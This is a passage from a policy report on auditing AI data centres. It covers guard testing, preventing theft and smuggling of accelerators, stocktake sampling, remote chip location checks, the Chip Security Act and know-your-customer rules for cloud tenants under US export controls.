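A security audit should not require a site to withstand a military attack, because almost every site would fail and auditors couldn't use the result to identify badly run ones. Operators cannot run their own air defences, and in the US, private companies generally may not even jam or shoot down a drone. A former federal prosecutor told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little about a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. The UAE has considered underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, but burying every large cluster would be extremely expensive.

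But a complete exemption would be too generous, because the operator chose the location and decides how to prepare for damage. Cheap drones also make it harder to separate military threats from criminal ones, since a small group could use one to attack a site's generators.

American nuclear rules offer a reasonable compromise, in which the state is responsible for stopping an enemy attack and the plant's owner for limiting the consequences. Under a 1967 regulation, owners need not design nuclear plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the regulator required plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, whatever the cause.

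The audit would not require a cluster to survive a direct hit, but it would require the developer to have a plan for one. The auditor would check that staff can evacuate, that the developer has decided which data to copy to a distant region, and that someone will guard a damaged building. After a strike, the walls may be open and emergency crews will enter without vetting, so the disks should already be encrypted, with their keys stored elsewhere. The developer also has to weigh the risk of losing a model against the risk of theft, because every backup is another copy to protect. It might reasonably keep no distant copy of some models, but it should decide this before an attack.

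The audit report should also state the risk of war at the location, so that tenants and insurers can judge it. Governments have not yet decided what responsibility they have for protecting such sites. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines the US government's duty to protect privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad.

### Testing the guards

A timing calculation assumes that the guards will follow the plan. American nuclear plants test this assumption with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a trained team plays the attackers. A 2005 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold these exercises at each plant at least once every three years.

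The Commission first defines the attackers that a private plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and any help from an insider. Inspectors study the plant and choose targets, which are sets of equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. Mock attackers then try to reach every item in a set while the guards try to stop them. Both sides use laser gear that registers hits, and referees watch for danger. A separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise. If the attackers succeed, the plant has to correct the weakness promptly.

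Much of this could apply to a cluster. RAND's classes describe types of attackers, but an exercise would also have to specify how many attackers there are and what tools they have. The targets could be a checkpoint server, a management switch and the cooling controls. The attackers would win by placing a sticker on the target equipment before the guards arrived, which is much safer than tampering with a live machine.

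The nuclear industry's use of force would carry over less well to data centres. Nuclear guards carry heavy weapons because a successful attack could release radiation. Many data-centre guards are unarmed and depend on the police. The intruder at the example site would finish in 7.5 minutes. If the police need 15 minutes to arrive, slowing the intruder by another 7.5 minutes may be more practical than arming the guards. Any exercise that involves the police needs their agreement and clear signals that it is not real, because an officer who mistakes an actor for a burglar might shoot.

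Nuclear exercises also show how such tests can mislead. Plants know about them in advance for safety reasons, so the guards are unusually alert. In 2004, the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that two guards at Y-12 had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 test. Around the same time, the nuclear industry hired its mock attackers from a company that already guarded about half of the country's plants. The cluster's auditor should therefore choose the attackers, keep their route secret and have no business with the guard company.

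A full exercise every year at every large site would probably cost too much and disturb uninvolved tenants. A cheaper routine would combine a full exercise every few years with several unannounced drills each year. In a drill, the auditor might open an alarmed door at 3 a.m. while a colleague is in the control room, time the guards' response and compare it with the response time in the site's plan.

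## Preventing the theft and diversion of accelerators

Guards and barriers protect accelerators only while they are in the building. Thieves can steal them in transit, the owner can secretly pass them to a prohibited buyer, and a chip sent for repair may never come back. Each kind of loss leaves evidence in a different place, so the auditor first has to know which kind to look for.

### Theft, diversion and loss at repair

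A thief inside the site has to get the hardware out of the building. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, but a technician can remove one accelerator and carry it out in a rucksack. Stealing servers in transit is easier because they are already loaded onto a lorry. In both cases the owner is the victim, so it usually wants the auditor to find weaknesses in its security.

Diversion is harder to detect than theft because the owner takes part in it and may falsify its own records. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of GPU servers to China using papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). An auditor who suspects diversion needs documents from people outside the deal, such as the supplier, the carrier and customs.

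Losses during repair or disposal are hard to notice because other accelerators leave the site legitimately in the same way. If 3% of the example site's accelerators fail each year, about 58 leave the building for repair or replacement every week. A dishonest employee who added two working accelerators to each week's shipment would remove more than 100 in a year.

Diversion probably accounts for by far the largest of these losses. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth over $11 billion, many times the value of the known thefts from lorries. The estimate is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that court cases and journalists have revealed just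 over ten schemes, and that nobody knows how much smuggling remains hidden. The true total would be twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is.

### The cargo thefts of 2026

NBC News reported that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of data-centre equipment in transit since June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. The goods included servers, memory, disks, routers and cable. NBC did not mention GPUs by name, so the number of accelerators stolen is unknown.

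Most of these thefts depend on fraud. The thieves take over a freight company's online account, learn which loads are valuable, and collect one by posing as the haulier. Overhaul, which sells cargo security, found deception in 92% of thefts of high-value technology shipments, according to Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses*.

Some thieves also use force. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes a trailer taking $13 million of server equipment to Georgia under escort. A car hit the escort vehicle, which carried off-duty police officers, and the trailer drove on and disappeared. A $10 million load of server-rack parts bound from California to Texas also disappeared. A tracking application was following that load, but someone had apparently faked its coordinates.

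Verisk CargoNet, which records cargo theft of all kinds, counted 677 incidents in the US and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier, but losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, according to Finance.ua's *В США похитили оборудование для ИИ и дата-центров*. The average loss per incident roughly tripled. Verisk's analysts attribute the rise to thefts of metals, infrastructure equipment and technology. Overhaul separately estimates that thefts of AI equipment exceeded $150 million in 2026.

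Much less is known about where the goods went, and IBTimes UK notes that the destinations of individual shipments have not become public. Law enforcement officials believe that some reach buyers in countries under US export controls, including China, and one industry expert told NBC that six or seven of every ten stolen cargoes of any kind end up overseas. But Kundu reports in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* that police found two stolen loads at a truck yard near Chicago. One was copper wire from Alabama, which police found with the help of a GPS tracker in the trailer, and the other was data-centre equipment from Florida.

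An audit confined to the data centre would miss thefts in transit, because the site's doors, cameras and seals can all pass inspection even if a lorry carrying server racks disappears. Overhaul puts the price of a leading AI server rack at about $3 million, so a lorry carrying ten of them takes about $30 million of equipment onto ordinary roads.

The audit should begin with the purchase orders. The auditor picks several recent deliveries and checks who confirmed the driver's identity, and whether they used contact details already on file or ones supplied with the booking. The auditor can also phone the logistics office, pose as the carrier and ask to change a delivery address. The office fails if it agrees without calling back on a known number. Valuable loads also need two independent trackers, so that a false position from one can be detected by comparing it with the other.

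### One server from factory to scrapping

A server for the example site may pass from its manufacturer to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the operator. Each handover should leave a record that both sides hold.

| Handover | Record the auditor should find | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier to carrier | Packing list with the serial number of the server and each accelerator, the seal number and the driver's identity | A late change of carrier or address |
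| Across a border | Export licence, or the exemption the exporter relied on, and customs entries in both countries | Different buyers or weights on the two entries |
| Carrier to site | Delivery note signed after staff checked the seal and serial numbers | A signature dated before anyone opened the crate |
| Storeroom to rack | Installation record with the serial numbers and rack position | Weeks in storage with no stated location |
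| Site to repairer | Fault report, approval by two people and a list of the parts that left | No fault in the monitoring logs |
| Repairer to site | Return note, or the supplier's confirmation of the replacement's serial number | A part that is months overdue |
| Owner to new buyer | Sale contract, checks on the buyer and a new export decision | A buyer with no suitable data centre |
| Owner to scrap dealer | Certificate of destruction listing every serial number | A total weight and no serial numbers |

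The auditor should get the other party's copy of a record directly from that party. An owner that diverts servers can forge a repair note, but it would then also need the repairer to falsely confirm that the servers arrived.

Even complete paperwork can't show that nobody opened a crate in transit. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies once sent employees to watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate. That is expensive, and the employees can be dishonest. Numbered seals are a cheaper substitute if the recipient checks the numbers against a list sent separately.

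The auditor needs to witness disposal because a working accelerator and a broken one look the same. Each year the auditor could read some of the serial numbers in one batch and then watch the batch go into the shredder. If the owner sells old chips instead, the auditor traces a sample of them to the buyer.

### The stocktake

A stocktake compares the chips that should be on site with the ones that are there:

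Expected number = delivered − returned to suppliers − sold − scrapped

Suppose suppliers have delivered 103,200 accelerators to the example site, including replacements. If the operator has returned 3,000 to suppliers and sent 200 for scrap, the site should still have 100,000. The auditor should get the delivery figure from the suppliers, because an operator hiding a diversion could omit a shipment from its own records.

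Each accelerator has a serial number on its label and another identifier in its electronics. Someone can move a label to a cheaper chip, but a secret key built into the hardware is much harder to copy. A careful auditor compares both identifiers with the purchase record.

The auditor has to select serial numbers from the register and look for the matching chips, to find any that are missing. The auditor also has to select chips from the racks and look them up in the register, to find any that are unexplained, some of which may have been stolen in transit from another company.

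#### Sampling

Reading a label may mean shutting down a server and opening it, so the auditor will usually check a random sample. The chance that the sample contains none of the missing chips is approximately:

(1 − share of chips checked)^(number of chips missing)

If 100 of the 100,000 accelerators are missing and the auditor checks 2,950 (2.95%) at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the missing ones is 0.9705^100, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing accelerator, and would find about three on average. The same 95% chance requires about 25,900 checks if only 10 are missing, and 95,000 if only one is.

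At ten minutes each, 2,950 checks take about 490 hours and 25,900 take more than 4,300 hours. Ten accelerators would be worth around $250,000 at the earlier price and would add almost nothing to a foreign training cluster. A sample of about 3,000 is a reasonable compromise if the main concern is organised diversion, but it will usually miss an employee who steals one chip a month.

The auditor should choose individual serial numbers at random, even though they will be spread over about 2,660 servers. Opening only 369 servers and reading all eight labels in each would also check about 2,950 accelerators, but it would invalidate the calculation. If thieves removed the 100 missing chips in 12 or 13 complete servers and left empty cases in their place, the auditor would have only about a 31% chance of opening one of those cases.

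A single mismatch between the inventory and the hardware does not prove theft, because a technician may have swapped two parts and recorded only one. The auditor traces the mismatch through the repair records and, if nobody can explain it, enlarges the sample. Spare parts need a full count because they are easier to carry away and removing them causes no outage that staff would notice.

#### Seals and exits

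Seals make later stocktakes faster. After a full count, the operator puts a numbered seal across each server's case. The next auditor opens every server with a damaged or unexpected seal, but only a sample of the others. A broken seal should match a repair record for the same day. The sample is still needed because seals don't stop anyone from opening a case, and a skilled thief may copy a seal or get in through another panel.

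Portal monitoring, which means checking everything that leaves through a fixed set of exits, is another way to detect theft between stocktakes. The idea comes from arms control. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. At a cluster, guards or scanners would compare each departing item with an approved list. Scales at the loading dock might reveal an unlisted server, but finding one accelerator in a rucksack takes a bag search or an X-ray machine.

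With the agreement of one senior manager, the auditor can test the exits by hiding a spare accelerator in a box of faulty disks and trying to take it out. The test should include a fire door and a rubbish collection.

### Checking every chip with software

Software can query all 100,000 accelerators in less time than a person needs to open a few servers. Querying is therefore better than inspecting a sample when only a few chips may be missing or when an auditor wants daily checks.

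Nvidia offers such a check in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that uses attestation, which auditors also use to verify firmware. According to Nvidia, a program on each server sends the chip's signed measurements to a remote Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

The service supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The example site's H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, so the service would provide an inventory and health data but no signed proof. The site's operator could falsify the readings by altering the software on the servers.

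Even a valid attestation doesn't show that a chip is in the building, because a server in another country could send the reply over the network. To check, the auditor could disconnect a randomly chosen rack during maintenance and see whether exactly the chips listed for that rack stop responding. Attestation also depends on Nvidia reporting failures honestly, although Nvidia has a commercial interest in good relations with its customers.

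Chips that are broken or in storage can't respond to a software query. It therefore makes sense to query every installed accelerator by software, then inspect by hand all the chips that don't reply and a smaller random sample of those that do. If 200 chips don't reply and the operator can produce only 190 of them, the auditor has found in a day that ten are unaccounted for, a gap that would have taken about 25,900 random checks to find.

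### Locating a chip by signal delay

An auditor can check where chips are by visiting a site, but a supplier or regulator tracking chips at hundreds of foreign sites needs a remote method. Most proposed methods estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel.

A computer at a known position, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back:

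Greatest possible distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of it. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further.

A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't make it travel faster than the cable allows. Interference therefore enlarges the area where the chip could be, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains, and an area that suddenly includes a forbidden country is a reason to investigate. This is the main advantage of signal delay over GPS, whose coordinates thieves seem to have faked in the Texas case. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepted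 that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but considered it precise enough for export controls.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the method, puts its precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That precision allows for no more than about 0.8 milliseconds of unexplained delay in the measurement. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the landmarks have to be close by. Even at its best, the method could distinguish a location in Singapore from one in mainland China, but not two warehouses in the same city. It would also be less reliable near a border, such as the one between Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

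Location checks work only if the chip is switched on and connected to an outside network, so they cannot cover stored chips or fully isolated clusters. A chip's signed reply shows only where the signing key is. Someone who extracted the key, or took control of the chip's firmware, could reply from an approved place while the chip worked elsewhere. The owner could also move the chip after a successful check, so checks need to be frequent.

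Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways to detect diverted chips: physical inspection, mailing chips to an inspector, inspection by video, inventory software and geolocation. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspection and geolocation by signal delay met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. However, Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal delay has serious limitations, and he recommends supplementing it with physical inspection, especially to follow up suspicions.

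That result concerns chips scattered around the world. Physical checks compare more favourably when an auditor is already at a large site, because most of the cost of the visit has already been paid.

### The Chip Security Act

The US may soon require some form of verification by law. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final bill. Neither chamber had passed the final bill when Eastland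 wrote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion as far as practicable. A June 2026 amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) keeps this deadline. The Act does not require the use of signal delay. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations (formal declarations by companies) and location trackers as possible mechanisms.

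Much therefore depends on what the Commerce Department chooses. A company's signed declaration would add little, because a company willing to smuggle chips is probably willing to sign a false one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text mentions only "periodic" inspections, which might give a dishonest owner time to remove incriminating items before the inspector arrives. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about wording is easy to confirm, and the Department could fix the problem by requiring unannounced visits. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the Act passes.

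BIS would have to run the system with few people. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to create work for ten more full-time employees and to cost $12 million over 2026 to 2031.

### Nvidia's requirement for overseas clouds

Nvidia acted before Congress did, announcing on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" outside the US, young companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, will have to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and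 signal delay.

The announcement leaves out most of what an auditor would want to know. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would check locations during a government audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia also named no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have moved into China in two years. The customers who install it may not be the ones most likely to smuggle.

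An auditor can use Fleet Intelligence as one source of evidence, but should compare its list of chips with delivery records and ask about every delivered chip that has never appeared on the list.

### The case against tracking

The chip industry's first objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but Nvidia's new requirement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain. It is still unknown whether the method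 works reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips.

Privacy is a harder problem. The Heritage Foundation replies that a delay check can confirm a location without sending any other data, which is true of a simple exchange of random numbers. But Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia data on utilisation, power, temperature and faults, which could show a supplier how heavily a developer is using its cluster. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. A regulator could protect privacy further by accepting a version that answers only the location check.

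Opponents also fear that the proposed Chip Security Act would create new points of attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator has also questioned Nvidia about back doors, and Nvidia denies that there are any. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the chip's owner would control the software and that the Act, by its own terms, does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders the chip.

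The comparison with Clipper seems exaggerated, because a location check gives nobody access to the user's data. But a program that runs on every server in a cluster is an attractive target, especially if it updates itself and connects to outside networks. A site that aims for SL4 or SL5 would have good reason to keep such a program off machines that hold the weights. Physical inspection suits those sites better, and there are few enough of them for inspectors to visit.

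Honest buyers bear part of the compliance burden. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was referring mainly to the US government's November rule, and said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. His answer suggests a reasonable bargain in which sites with good tracking and a clean stocktake get licences faster. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act's direct burden on companies that need no licence to be small, but its estimate excludes the cost of meeting new licence conditions, which would probably be larger.

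The hardest objection to location tracking is that a forbidden user may be able to use a chip remotely, without moving it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result for both. Supporters can fairly reply that tracking is meant to stop smuggling and that other rules cover rental. But making smuggling harder also makes renting more attractive, so an operator that can account for every accelerator still has to show who is using them.

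## Checking who the major tenants are

To find out who uses the accelerators, an auditor examines how the operator chooses and monitors its tenants. Most of the method comes from banking, where know-your-customer checks (KYC) are meant to stop criminals from using accounts. The checks have five steps:

1. Identify the customer. The operator looks the company up in the official register and confirms that the person signing the contract has the authority to do so.
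2. Find out who is behind it. The operator traces the ownership up to the beneficial owners, who are people, and to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group.
3. Screen all these names against official lists of restricted parties, such as the US Entity List.
4. Rate the risk. A university that rents eight accelerators for a weekend needs less scrutiny than a new company that rents 3,000.
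5. Watch for change. A customer can get a new owner, or a government can add it to a list, long after it signs the contract.

The US rule of November 2026 applies to customers based in Macau or in any of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Most companies in those places aren't on any restricted-party list, so an operator that only screens names will miss them.

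Ownership percentages can also be misleading. In September 2025 BIS extended its list-based restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least 50%. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that exporters cannot comply without tracing a foreign customer to its ultimate beneficial owners. Suppose a listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a tenant. The holding company is restricted because of its owner, and this makes the tenant restricted too, even though the listed company's indirect share of the tenant is only 25%. BIS (2025) suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension, so an operator has to confirm the rule's current status before relying on it.

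### What an operator can see of a tenant's work

Even a perfect identity check doesn't show what a tenant does with the machines. A Singapore company with Singaporean owners could train a model under contract for a company in Beijing, and its identity records would look the same as if it were training the model for itself.

An operator can learn a good deal without reading the tenant's data. The bill shows how many accelerators the tenant rented and for how long, which limits how much computing it could have done. For example, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. A tenant with that bill can't have trained a model that needed much more computing than that at this site alone.

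Power and network measurements give some indication of what a tenant is running. In a large training run, the servers work in step for weeks, exchange a lot of data with each other and send little outside. Their power use drops together when they save a checkpoint or a server fails. A finished model that serves the public is busier when its users are awake, and it sends out a steady stream of small replies. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could use such data, much of which they already collect, to tell broad types of work apart.

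These inferences are only probable. A weather simulation can resemble a training run, and so can a finished model processing a large archive overnight. Some training methods have the model generate millions of answers and learn from the best ones, which looks like a mixture of training and ordinary use. A tenant that knows what the operator measures can run pointless calculations to hide the pattern. The daily pattern of use may suggest where a model's users live, but it would not distinguish Singapore from China, which share a time zone.

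The operator therefore also has to ask the tenant what it uses the machines for and compare the answer with the measurements. If a tenant says it runs a customer-service chatbot, but its machines work at a constant rate for six weeks and then send a terabyte to an unfamiliar address, the operator has good reason to ask who received the data.

Tenants may reasonably object that this amounts to surveillance, because detailed power or timing measurements can reveal something about a model's design, and an operator may be a tenant's competitor. Hourly averages are enough to estimate total computing and would reveal much less than second-by-second records. The operator could delete the averages after the annual audit unless a law requires keeping them longer.

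### Early proposals for computing

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes applying KYC to computing. Cloud providers would check customers whose use exceeded a computing threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would change as technology improved and would be high enough to exempt ordinary customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over chip export controls, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller has little influence over a chip once it has shipped.

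In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify every foreign customer, along with anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models that could help in cyberattacks.

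The Department doesn't seem to have issued a final version. The reports on AI training lost their legal basis when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, but the identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021.

The 2024 proposal had no minimum size and covered even free trials, which left it open to the objection that KYC burdens small customers. Suppose a thorough ownership search costs $2,000. At the earlier price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a student who rents one accelerator for 100 hours pays $200, so the check would cost ten times as much as the rental. A customer with 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule, pays about $1.1 million a month, so the same check would cost about 0.2% of the first month's bill. A size threshold therefore removes most of the cost, although customers can try to stay below it by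 splitting their rentals.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have used such a threshold. It covered operators of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, and applied to both American and foreign customers. Before a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Newsom's main criticism was that the bill concentrated on the largest and most expensive models.

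BIS issued warnings about particular kinds of customer. Its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, included a "red flag" about cloud providers in the US that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). In May 2025 BIS added that supplying a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military or weapons uses (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

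In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made customer checks a condition of some export licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the export of certain chips to China, requires the recipient to have rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. BIS also requires the applicant to list remote users located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

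### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends this approach to data centres outside the US. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give a restricted company "direct or indirect access" to more than 12 million TPP. The requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such access, as Jones Day points out, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

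Law firms describe the restricted companies differently. Jones Day includes companies merely located in China or another embargoed country, and companies owned or controlled by people or companies there. The trigger in BIS's text is narrower and depends only on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. However, the text also requires data centres and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries. An operator therefore has to find out whether a customer has a 10% Chinese shareholder, even though that shareholding alone would not require a licence.

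The control regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and its stated aim is to control computing power in foreign data centres. It does not seem to apply if an American company buys chips and installs them in Ohio, because the chips never leave the US. The firms also describe it as covering data centres anywhere in the world, but the phrase "wherever located" in the text does not change which transactions it regulates. A Chinese company might still rent the Ohio chips remotely, subject to other US restrictions. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

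Each company along the supply chain has to question the next:

1. The chip supplier asks the data centre whether any of its customers are restricted companies, and obtains and keeps records of the data centre's own KYC checks.
2. If the sale needs no licence, the supplier tells the data centre that it will need one if it later provides restricted companies with more than the threshold amount of computing.
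3. The data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If one of them is a reseller, the data centre also needs to know about the reseller's clients, because indirect access counts.

The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten. The Singapore company with a contract from Beijing could therefore trigger the licence requirement even though nobody in China logs in to the cluster.

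If the data centre refuses to answer the supplier's questions, Katten advises that the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The National Law Review and Jones Day instead treat a refusal as a red flag that the supplier has to resolve before it ships. The second reading fits the existing export regulations better, because they distinguish a red flag from knowledge and allow an exporter to resolve a red flag by investigating. A supplier could, for example, obtain the missing ownership records from another source. In practice the difference is small, since a supplier that ships without resolving the red flag may be found to have deliberately avoided the truth.

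A data centre that provided significant computing to restricted companies before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under BIS's text, it must hold the licence by that date, not just have applied for it, and BIS decides each case individually. A data centre that continues without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which could cut off its supply of new chips. If a data centre takes on such a customer after publication, the 90 days do not apply, and its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence for the change of use.

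A tenant's purpose matters as well as its identity. For example, a Chinese online shop could rent thousands of accelerators abroad under the exemption for commercial recommender systems and then use them to train a language model. An auditor should therefore compare the report that BIS requires with the load measurements.

Strict checks may drive customers to less careful providers. This was a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, which covered only American cloud companies and their resellers, but it is weaker against the 2026 rule because foreign providers also need US-controlled chips. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. But a restricted company could still use a provider with smuggled chips or rent Chinese-made accelerators, and properly run KYC checks at other sites would not prevent either.

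### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS traditionally controls the movement of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On that view, renting a chip in Malaysia to a company in Beijing is a service, not an export.

BIS had also supported a proposed law, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote use. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it lacked that power. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

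BIS's best argument is that the rule controls what happens to the hardware. US regulations have long restricted exports for particular uses, and they count a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. A data centre that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company has arguably changed their use. The argument is strong when a supplier knows about the Chinese customer before it ships the chips, but weaker when a foreign operator has owned the chips for two years and has only signed a new customer.

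A court may not settle the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions under the Act from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. An operator that ignored the rule would therefore take a considerable risk, even if its lawyers thought BIS had exceeded its powers.

BIS also claims much of this was already illegal. In October 2023 it restricted chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now says these words included chips whose computing power a Chinese company rented from someone else.

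Most of the evidence suggests that BIS's earlier wording did not ban foreign cloud companies from renting chips to Chinese customers. The example in that wording is a Chinese cloud company that receives chips outside China, not a foreign cloud company with Chinese customers. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that the old restriction remained in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the restriction applies to Chinese-owned companies even when they receive the chips outside China, which also describes delivery rather than rental. The new rule's text calls the measure a "new control" and a "logical extension of existing controls". An extension would hardly be necessary if the earlier wording had already banned such rentals.

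Companies acted as though rental was legal. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while companies in China appeared free to rent them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also says that Chinese companies had been able to rent such capacity abroad. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of that committee, which covers US competition with China, praised the government for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", a term that normally means the law had not forbidden the practice.

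An auditor can record which restricted companies rented computing before 19 November 2026, how much they used and what legal advice the operator had, and leave lawyers to decide whether those rentals were violations.

### The reseller's largest client

Suppose the example site is in Norway, and the reseller's largest client is a Singapore company that rents 3,000 H100s for $4.3 million a month. Those chips total about 47.5 million TPP, four times the threshold. The reseller has a copy of the director's passport and a certificate from the Singapore company register. The auditor then traces who owns the client.

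| Question | Passport and registration check | Ownership tracing |
|---|---|---|
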